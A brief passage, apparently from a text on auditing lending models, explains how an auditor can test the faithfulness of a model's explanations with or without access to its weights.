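If a lender trains the model, an auditor has to treat the model's explanations as claims by the lender. With access to the weights, the auditor can repeat the interventions on a random sample of cases and count how often the explanations are right. Without that access, the auditor can check only explanations of how the input influenced the output, by changing the wording of the application and resubmitting it.
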